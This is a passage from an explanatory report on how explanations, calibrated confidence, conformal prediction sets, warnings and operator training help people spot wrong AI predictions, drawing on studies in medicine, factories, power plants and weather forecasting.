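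φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all *n* inputs, S is a set of inputs already given to the model, and v(S) is the risk the model predicts from those inputs alone. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Suppose that a model predicts whether a pump will fail, using a vibration reading and a temperature reading. It gives a risk of 10% when it knows neither, 40% with vibration alone, 20% with temperature alone and 70% with both. Two inputs have only two possible orders:

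| Order | Change from vibration | Change from temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 10% to 40%: +30 points | 40% to 70%: +30 points |
| Temperature first | 20% to 70%: +50 points | 10% to 20%: +10 points |
| Average | **+40 points** | **+20 points** |

The contributions add up to the prediction (10 + 40 + 20 = 70). An engineer who sees that vibration contributed 40 points can measure the pump's vibration with a portable meter. If the pump is running smoothly, the sensor is probably broken and she can override the warning.

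Without the vibration reading, the model predicts 20%, so she should not subtract 40 from 70 and conclude that the true risk is 30%. Together, the vibration and temperature readings add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley method assigns half of that extra risk to each. The 40 points for vibration therefore include 10 that also depend on temperature.

A missing input would be much harder to find. If the pump's seal is leaking and the model has no leak sensor, the contributions still add up to the full prediction, so the display looks complete. One of the power plant's field operators told Dix and colleagues that a person standing next to an engine may hear strange noises that nobody can hear in the control room. An explanation based on the sensors would not include those noises.

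A broken sensor can also hide a real failure. If the vibration sensor is stuck at a normal value, vibration adds nothing to the predicted risk, so the engineer sees a low score and no suspicious contribution. Feature attributions are therefore probably better at exposing false alarms than missed failures.

### Two methods can give different reasons

A model with two inputs has four values of v(S) to calculate, but the brake pad model, with 1,400 inputs, would have 2¹⁴⁰⁰, so software has to estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Martens and colleagues warn that different inputs can come out as important when the software is run twice on the same case with different random samples.

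Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. If either reading in the pump example alone gave a risk of 65%, and both together still gave 70%, a method that removes one reading at a time would give each reading only five points. The Shapley method would give each 30 points, the average of 55 and 5. Both calculations are correct. Removing a reading shows how much the prediction depends on it when the other is available, while the Shapley method divides the whole rise in risk between the two.

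Clinicians may not be troubled when two explanation methods give different reasons for the same alert. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient is likely to get worse and lists the three main factors behind the alert according to each method. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while the second method did not list that sign. Participants mostly did not mind, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and one doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion.

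Every alert in these scenarios was correct, so the interviews cannot show whether disagreement between explanation methods helps or hinders someone looking for an error. At work, a nurse does not know in advance whether an alert is accurate. If one method attributes the alert to heart rate and another to blood pressure, and she finds that the heart rate reading is wrong, she still can't tell whether the alert would have appeared without that error. Running the model again with a corrected reading would show whether it would.

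### Clinicians given wrong recommendations with reasons

The older medical experiments offer little evidence that explanations protect people from wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one. A third of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers made up all the recommendations and attributed each to a different model, so clinicians could not learn where a particular model erred, just as they could not on the first day with a new system.

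A panel of five experts scored each drug 1 if it was the best choice for the patient, 0.5 if it was a fair choice and 0 if it was the worst. Clinicians averaged 0.357 unaided. When given a wrong recommendation, they averaged 0.298 with no explanation, 0.262 when the explanation listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation, and 0.327 when it gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as a preference for sedating drugs when a patient has insomnia.

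Only the score for wrong recommendations with feature explanations, 0.262, differed significantly from the unaided score. The study does not establish that the explanations made wrong recommendations more harmful, because the 95% confidence interval with features (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps widely with the interval without an explanation (0.250 to 0.345). The safer conclusion is that the features did not help clinicians reject wrong recommendations.

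In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested heatmaps on a larger scale. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from patient descriptions and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's acute respiratory failure. The researchers had trained some of the AI models to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

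| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

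Heatmaps may add little to ordinary predictions too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. With a heatmap as well, it rose to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

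The best evidence for heatmaps comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The participants were people who do the work for a living. In one experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for faults such as missing components. In the other, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heatmap.

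The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of faulty items caught) and specificity (the share of sound items passed). Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists.

Heatmaps helped factory workers and radiologists in different ways. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for radiologists without heatmaps, but they did better overall because they also overruled fewer correct predictions.

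The published percentages also make it possible to estimate how many errors there were to catch. They fit an AI that was wrong on only five images in each experiment, which gives these averages per person:

| | Wrong predictions overruled | Correct predictions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 4.3 of 5 | 12.7 of 195 |
| Factory, score and heatmap | 4.8 of 5 | 2.7 of 195 |
| Radiology, score only | 2.9 of 5 | 12.4 of 45 |
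| Radiology, score and heatmap | 2.5 of 5 | 8.1 of 45 |

In the factory experiment, heatmaps helped workers catch an average of 0.5 more errors and avoid ten needless overrides each. Most of the benefit in both experiments therefore came from accepting correct predictions. That is valuable, but it would not help much with a new system that is wrong far more often than its supplier claims. The radiology result is also weak evidence that heatmaps made participants worse at catching errors, because there were only five errors per person.

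The factory workers had an unusually good way to check the AI because they could compare the area the heatmap marked with a reference image of a faultless product, as they do in their normal work. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmaps did not slow them down.

### Written rationales on two kinds of puzzle

None of these earlier experiments tested an argument written by a language model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* (2026) did, using questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty university students each answered ten questions and saw ChatGPT's answer to each one, which was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only ChatGPT's answers, and other groups also saw the model's rationale, a human expert's rationale, or the model's stated probabilities. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT and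 chose the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers. The model's rationales raised recoveries from 22 to 38 out of 80 and agreement with correct answers from 75 to 107 out of 120. Two-thirds of the gain in accuracy therefore came from students accepting more correct answers, although here the rationales seem to have helped with wrong ones as well. Only the group that saw the model's rationales scored higher than the AI alone, which got 60%.

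The size of the effect on recovery is uncertain. The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error, and its comparisons between individual groups concern accuracy. Students failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers even with the rationales.

The same paper reports no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Among 80 students who had AI help, those who saw written rationales recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, and agreed with 84.2% of its correct ones. A group that saw probabilities had the highest recovery rate, 37.5%. These differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the groups did not all see predictions from the same model, so the wrong answers may have differed in difficulty.

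An earlier test with 27 students separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. Students solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a rationale or a heatmap explaining it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

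The researchers suggest that a written argument suits a written question, while a student checking a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. But the experiments also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, wrote the rationales for the visual puzzles, so poorer rationales could explain part of the difference.

### Evidence for and against each answer

A rationale normally defends one answer. Evaluative AI instead shows evidence for and against several answers and recommends none. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the reporting of illegal posts. Its 450 participants, recruited online in Germany, read a simulated social media feed with two illegal posts and had to choose which provision of German criminal law each one broke. One third worked without AI, one third saw a single highlighted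 provision with a short justification, and one third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions.

The AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, 74.0% of participants who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single recommendation. When it was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

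The researchers also varied how the AI was wrong. They measured the advantage of two-sided evidence as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The odds are the number of correct choices per wrong choice, so 74.0% correct gives odds of about 2.8 and 46.0% gives about 0.85.

| AI's error | Example | Odds ratio for two-sided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Incitement to crime instead of hate speech | 11.0 |
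| Too broad | A related provision that covers too much | about 4.4 |
| Out of scope | A provision with no legal relevance | about 0.8 |

The last two figures are the near-miss ratio multiplied by the published adjustments for the other two error types. The ratio for overly broad errors did not differ reliably from the near-miss ratio. By this calculation, two-sided evidence appears to give no advantage on out-of-scope errors, although Sekwenz and colleagues state that it helped with all three types. People given a single recommendation already did much better on out-of-scope errors than on near misses, probably because an irrelevant provision is easy to reject without help.

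This is an encouraging result because near misses are the errors that an operator is most likely to accept. However, decisions took longer with two-sided evidence. When the AI help was correct, the median decision on a post took 236 seconds, compared with 204 with a recommendation. If the lower accuracy on correct predictions is also real, the choice between the two formats depends on how often the AI errs. Two-sided evidence raised accuracy by 28 points on wrong predictions and lowered it by 4.7 on correct ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 14% of cases. A site could reasonably start with two-sided evidence while the error rate is unknown, and reconsider once staff have better figures.

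The experiment does not show that the arguments caused the improvement. The single-recommendation format highlighted the wrong provision, while the two-sided format highlighted nothing, and some of its arguments were little more than placeholders. Removing the highlight may have helped as much as adding the arguments. In addition, the participants were members of the public who made only two reports each. A call screener with hundreds of cases might stop reading the arguments.

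### What plant operators made of explanations

Studies with industrial operators have mostly examined whether explanations are useful, not whether they help operators spot false alarms. Dix and colleagues interviewed five operators from the German power plant in September 2023, for about 15 minutes each. All five gave their highest rating to the chart showing how much each sensor contributed to an anomaly, because they could use it to decide where to send a field operator. They also liked seeing the actual and expected readings together, which their existing screens did not allow.

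These ratings concern finding the cause of a real fault. An operator who can go straight to the right sensor will save time, but she may not be able to recognise a false alarm. Dix and colleagues also intended the dashboard to help operators judge whether an anomaly was real, but they demonstrated it on stored data and did not count how many false alarms the operators caught.

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 control room operators from a mine and a paper pulp plant, where conditions respond slowly to adjustments. The researchers covered the model's forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Someone who understands why a model makes its forecasts should be able to do this reasonably well.

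Only four of the 13 operators in the reported results used the explanations as intended. The others looked at the sensors they usually relied on and predicted what the process would do. At the mine, operators struggled because some of those sensors were missing from the display. The researchers learned the reason only after asking several follow-up questions.

An operator's own forecast can still be a good check on the model, but this test doesn't distinguish forecasting the process from understanding the model, because both lead to the same answer when the model is right. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing correct and incorrect model forecasts in future tests. An operator who predicts the process rather than the model's output would then fail on the incorrect forecasts.

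### Do explanations help when they make an answer cheaper to check?

One proposal is that an explanation helps people catch errors when it makes the answer easier to check, which could reconcile many of these results. Sekwenz and colleagues, citing work by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld among others, similarly warn that explanations can increase overreliance when people find them hard to verify.

Suppose that one prediction in ten is wrong and that accepting a wrong one causes ten minutes of extra work. Checking every prediction then prevents at most one minute of extra work per case on average, so it is worthwhile only if each check takes less than a minute. An explanation that cuts the check from three minutes to 20 seconds makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes two minutes to read does not.

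The factory result fits this well, because a worker could check the prediction in seconds by comparing the marked component with the reference image. The LSAT results also fit well, because a student can compare each step of a rationale with the text of the question. In the visual puzzles, the rationale was harder to compare with the shapes, and recovery was poor.

The biased models in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues are the strongest counterexample. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians should quickly see that bone density is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, yet their accuracy barely recovered.

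A defender of the proposal could reply that the heatmap made it easy to check the model's reasoning, but not the diagnosis. An 80-year-old with fragile bones may still have pneumonia, and the clinician has to work that out from the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray. Jabbour also pointed out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, and someone unused to heatmaps may not realise that a bright patch over a bone is a warning sign.

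This reply explains why heatmaps did not raise accuracy above the unaided level, but not why accuracy stayed so far below it. Even without a better reason from the heatmap, a clinician who noticed the bad one could have ignored the AI and made her own diagnosis. Clinicians who did that averaged 73.0%, while those who saw biased predictions with heatmaps averaged 63.9%. Many of them therefore either missed the bad reason or failed to act on it.

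The proposal therefore also requires, at least, that operators can recognise a bad explanation and are willing to set the prediction aside when they see one. Even then, researchers could explain away any failure by saying afterwards that the explanation was too hard to check. To avoid this, they could first measure how quickly and accurately operators can check an answer with and without each explanation, then test whether those measurements predict which explanations help operators catch errors.

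## What else can tell an operator when to doubt a prediction?

Operators who are given an explanation must still judge whether the reasons behind a prediction are good. Developers can also mark the predictions most likely to be wrong, teach operators which kinds of cases the system handles badly, or change the steps operators follow before they decide.

A warning can be useful even if it is often mistaken. Suppose a system is right in 85% of cases, and a warning appears on 60% of its wrong predictions and 10% of its correct ones. In 1,000 cases, the warning marks 90 of the 150 wrong predictions and 85 of the 850 correct ones. An operator who overrode every marked prediction would correct 90 errors and introduce 85, so she would gain almost nothing. If she instead rechecked the 175 marked cases, less than a fifth of the total, she could find up to 60% of the errors. However, she might accept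 the 60 unmarked errors more readily because no warning appeared.

### Stated confidence has to be calibrated

Many systems attach a probability to each prediction, and a low probability is a reason for doubt. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that events given 70% occur about 70% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in a Korean rainfall model. The model uses radar images to predict no rain, light rain or heavy rain at each point on a map, up to six hours ahead.

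They used a common measure called expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups the predictions by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 55% of them right, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

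| Hours ahead | Calibration error before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 0.3 |

The correction was a form of temperature scaling. A neural network gives each possible answer a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. For example, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 84%, 11% and 4%. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a number T, which the developer fits to past cases with known outcomes. With T = 2, the same scores become 63%, 23% and 14%. The most likely answer stays the same, so the forecasts are as accurate as before and only look less certain. Kim and colleagues let T vary from point to point on the map. They estimated the errors in the table from random samples of 250 points, so the uneven pattern after correction may partly be noise.

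A calibrated probability can still be uninformative. If 2% of patients on a ward develop a condition, a system that gives every patient a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a nurse. Calibration can also fail at a new site, and correcting it requires data on local outcomes, which take time to collect.

Little evidence suggests that stated probabilities alone help people spot errors. In the law school test experiment described earlier, students who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than students who saw only the model's answers.

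### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A system can also warn the operator when a case is unlike its training data. In one simple version, the developer measures the distance from each training case to its nearest neighbour and sets a threshold that only 1% of these distances exceed. If a new case is further than this threshold from every training case, the operator sees a warning. A turbine running at −25°C would trigger the warning if the training data contained no temperatures below zero.

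This kind of warning doesn't depend on knowing outcomes, so it can work from the first day. It might have caught the change in soil moisture values that led ECMWF's model to falsely forecast rain, if the new values fell outside the old range. If the warning appears on 1% of cases in the training data but 30% at a new site, staff will probably start to ignore it, but a manager can learn from the increase that the site differs from the training data.

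A warning about unfamiliar inputs would miss faults that leave the inputs looking normal. It would not trigger if a sensor were stuck at an ordinary value, or if the usual vital signs carried a different risk at a particular hospital. The model may also predict correctly on an unfamiliar case. Whether the warning helps operators reject wrong predictions therefore depends on how often predictions for unfamiliar cases are wrong, which a site can check only once it knows the outcomes.

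### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. Suppose a model estimates the probability of each possible cause of a pump fault. The developer takes 99 past faults that the model did not train on and gives each an error score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true cause. If the model gave the true cause a probability of 90%, the fault scores 0.1.

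The developer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the threshold. Its position in the list is

(number of calibration cases + 1) × coverage = (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

If this is not a whole number, the developer rounds it up. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. For a new fault, the set then contains every cause with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 20%. If the model gives a worn bearing 55%, a blocked filter 25%, a leaking seal 15% and a faulty sensor 5%, the engineer sees "worn bearing or blocked filter". If it gives the bearing 95%, she sees only "worn bearing". A set with several causes means that the model cannot narrow the fault down to one.

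If the new fault comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. In 90 of those places, the score is no larger than the threshold, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the true cause. This is also true for a bad model, although its sets will be larger.

At a new plant, the first condition often fails. If the plant's pumps are older and harder for the model to diagnose, perhaps only 70% of the new scores fall below 0.80. The sets then contain the true cause 70% of the time, but the display still shows 90%. The developer can restore the guarantee by recalculating the threshold from 99 faults at the new plant, which a silent trial could supply if engineers record the true causes. The developer would also have to recalculate the threshold after each model update, because updates change the scores.

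When failures are rare, prediction sets can meet an overall coverage target while missing every failure. If 2% of turbines fail in a given period, a set that only ever contains "will not fail" is correct 98% of the time. To guarantee 90% coverage for failures, the developer has to set a separate threshold using at least nine past failures. With eight, the formula gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to nine, so it requires a ninth score when there are only eight. At one failure a month, as in the brake pad project, collecting nine would take about nine months.

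The guarantee covers the sets and not the operator's decisions. An engineer who sees two possible causes still has to choose between them, and may choose badly.

### How operators read an uncertainty display

Operators may not interpret a confidence figure the way its designers intended. For *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis from a project at the engineering company ABB, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) showed four operators at a Swedish paper mill a prototype that forecast the brightness of pulp during bleaching. It displayed a shaded band around the forecast and a confidence of 42%.

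Most of the operators took 42% confidence to be the chance that the forecast would match the actual result. This reading is natural but needs a range, because a forecast of 70 will almost never be exactly right. If the figure means a 42% chance of landing between 69 and 71, and the errors follow a bell curve, the pulp is almost certain to reach a target of 65 but has only an even chance of reaching 70. One operator said that the number alone "doesn't say much" without context, and others wanted to know why confidence was low. One correctly described the shaded band as the margin within which the result might fall, while another did not understand it.

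Low confidence figures did not necessarily make operators want to override the forecast. One operator considered a forecast with 42% confidence more reliable than the mill's current manual process. This comparison is sensible because rejecting a doubtful prediction helps only if the operator has something better. Another operator distrusted the mill's sensors, which staff seldom calibrated. If the sensor readings are wrong, a confidence figure calculated from them may be wrong too.

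All four valued seeing past forecasts beside the actual results. In earlier interviews, however, one operator had warned that such a record could give a false sense of security because conditions always change. Ljungberg and Kjellberg collected opinions but did not test whether the display led anyone to reject a wrong forecast.

### Teaching operators where the system fails

The players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly line game learned which cases the AI got wrong by losing money. Staff could make fewer costly mistakes if someone identified those cases first and taught staff to recognize them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this with 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

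One group of 50 workers first worked through nine examples on different topics. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at related examples and wrote a rule for when to use the AI. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely answers matched the correct wording, this group scored 58.2, about the same as the 57.6 of a group without these lessons. The half who found the right rules scored 62.8 and the other half scored 53.5, but the lessons may not explain this difference, since more careful workers would probably do better at both the rules and the questions.

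Teaching did not help workers reject the AI's wrong answers. The published averages imply that taught workers handed the AI about 51% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 39% for untaught workers. The comparison put taught workers at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Still, workers who had written the right rules often failed to follow them.

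A later team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM automated more of the process in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Their software compares people's answers with the AI's and finds groups of similar cases in which people use the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words, then refines the description using cases that fall just outside the group. For a group of apple pictures, for example, this step changed the description from "fruit" to "apple".

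In each lesson, a person judges one case from a group and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the group's description, more examples and advice on whether to use the AI for that group, and they repeat any lessons they got wrong. The researchers tested this on two tasks, deciding whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants saw the advice beside each new case, either after the lessons or without them.

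| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Of the three kinds of added help, only lessons on their own made a significant difference, and only for traffic lights. They raised accuracy by 5.4 points, or about one more correct image in 20. Accuracy was 80.4% with a simpler lesson that gave feedback on examples but no descriptions. This is too close to the 82.6% for lessons with descriptions to show that the descriptions caused the gain.

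The exam lessons may have failed because people already had a reason to doubt the AI, GPT-3.5. It wrote a one-sentence explanation for each answer, and in many of these explanations it wrote that it could not tell. Showing advice beside each exam question without lessons seemed to lower accuracy, although the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The advice also added six seconds per question.

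Mozannar and colleagues do not report separate results for correct and wrong predictions. After the traffic light lessons, participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.5% without lessons, so some of the gain may have come from accepting more correct predictions. The lessons also relied on the right answer to each case and on answers from 25 people who had done the task with and without the AI. A hospital would not have such data on its first day with a new system.

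### Practising on the system's mistakes

Practice at finding errors may help operators catch them. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people recruited online tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They decided alone, then saw an AI's answer with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and could change their minds. The AI was right on eight reviews in each batch of ten.

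Between two batches, most participants did a debugging exercise with eight other reviews. They corrected the highlighting where a word seemed to point the wrong way, said whether the AI was right, and received feedback. The table shows averages for everyone who did the exercise.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Switched from a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
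| Overall accuracy | 67% | 63% |

The exercise did not make people better at rejecting wrong answers. They used the AI less, although it was better at the task than they were, and their accuracy fell significantly. The exercise may not have caused the fall, because the changes did not differ significantly from those in a control group that read the same eight reviews without feedback. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so participants may also have been tired.

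The exercise probably failed for two reasons related to its design. The AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but only two in ten of the real ones, so anyone who took the practice as typical would have trusted it too little. The researchers also made the AI wrong equally often whether the highlighting was helpful or not, so participants could learn that the AI makes mistakes but not which answers to doubt. Trainers who include extra errors should probably tell operators how common those errors are in normal use.

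### Showing weak spots with the forecast

Operators may forget a lesson by the time they need it. The interface by Kim and colleagues shows forecasters how the rain model has performed in the kind of weather they are looking at. A second model classifies the current radar images as dry or as one of five rainfall types, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm. The forecaster then sees past accuracy for that category, a heatmap of the model's reasoning, and a map of its confidence.

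The researchers chose these three after meetings with Korea's weather research institute. Forecasters wanted to know the model's systematic biases in each type of weather before deciding whether to use it. But some types had very little data. The rarest, inland cyclones, had 24 labelled cases, with only about five in the sorting model's test set. The sorting model's overall accuracy of 93% therefore gives little assurance that it recognises inland cyclones, and if it picks the wrong type, the forecaster sees the track record for that type instead of the right one.

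The researchers also found a weakness in the model's design. Each point in the forecast depends mainly on radar data from within about 150 km. A storm moving at 60 km an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so the model may have little relevant data for predicting rain that arrives later. From the first day, a forecaster could use a storm's speed to work out which predictions to doubt, without waiting to see errors.

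Four forecasters rated the interface. They trusted the predictions more with the added information, particularly the accuracy by rainfall type and the confidence map. They found the heatmaps hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use the heatmaps or the confidence map at work, where they have to decide quickly. These ratings measure trust and expected use, not whether the interface helps forecasters reject a wrong forecast.

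### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they accept advice, for instance by requiring an initial answer, delaying the recommendation or showing it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, so those designs could be hard to keep in use.

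An operator who answers first can compare her answer with the prediction, but she may still abandon her initial answer, as some participants did in the heart-sound experiment. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions both unaided and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when they were right on their own and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

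Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the operator may also matter less for overall accuracy than for catching errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second. That comparison does not show which order helped physicians reject wrong advice.

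In the Mars landing experiment mentioned at the start, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they first learn about the situation. Some participants saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle before they assessed a landing plan, while others saw only the plan. In one version, the AI was right in 60% of cases and failed under a condition that participants did not know about. Participants who saw the background information made better decisions and were better at working out when the AI failed.

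This result is encouraging, but it is not evidence that operators should judge first, because every participant had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The groups with background information also saw the AI's assessment of the landing conditions, which was always correct, so they had more information to use. The result supports giving operators evidence of their own, as Allegheny's call screeners had, more than any particular order of steps.

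### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A gentler approach draws attention to doubtful advice without changing the steps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had at least ten hours of training in using a language model. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations.

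The treatment group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models from different families. The 7.6-point gain in diagnostic reasoning mentioned earlier has a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial was registered to test whether the cues make physicians less likely to accept incorrect recommendations, but the main result is one score across all six cases. If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the faulty ones was about 15 points. But green lights may also have encouraged physicians to follow the sound recommendations, which would make the gain on the faulty ones smaller. The trial is therefore good evidence that the cues improved decisions, but only indirect evidence that they helped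 physicians reject wrong advice.

The traffic light also depends on the other models not making the same mistake. If each of three models misses an error 30% of the time and their misses are unrelated, all three miss it in only 2.7% of cases, compared with 30% if they always miss the same errors. Planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than errors that come from something none of them has learned, so the traffic light may work less well on ChatGPT's natural mistakes.

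Ratings from other models need no local outcomes, so a hospital could use them from the first day. The benchmark figure is riskier at that stage because it describes performance on someone else's test. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also started with a high accuracy figure that soon stopped being true.

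## How can an operator's correction change the model?

The methods described so far can help an operator catch a wrong prediction, but only correcting the model can stop it from making the same mistake again. A correction usually starts with an override, and the people who handle the override can easily lose information or draw the wrong lesson from it.

### From one wrong prediction to a changed model

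Suppose the brake pad model warns of a failure on turbine 50 and the engineer decides not to send a crew. If the software stores only "warning dismissed", a developer reading the record later can't tell what was wrong with the warning. A useful record also contains the inputs, the model version and the engineer's reason, for instance that the brake caliper could not have been as hot as recorded after the turbine had stood still all night.

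The developer then looks for the cause by running the model again with a plausible temperature. If the warning disappears, the sensor needs repair and the model may be fine. If the reading was correct, the model may have learned a false link, such as one between cold mornings and worn pads. The engineer may also be wrong and the pad may be wearing out, so someone should inspect the pad before anyone changes the model.

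After changing the model, the developer tests it on past cases, including some not used in the correction. A change that removes false warnings on cold mornings could also remove warnings of real failures on those mornings. The compatibility score described earlier can help reveal new errors of this kind.

### Marking an input the model should not use

A corrected answer shows that a prediction was wrong but not why. After a false warning on a cold morning, retraining might make the model less sensitive to the cold, or less sensitive to caliper heat, which is a real sign of wear. In explanatory interactive learning, the operator sees which inputs influenced the prediction and marks those the model should not use. Training then reduces the model's dependence on them.

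Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty for sensitivity to the marked inputs. Training minimises

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [ Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

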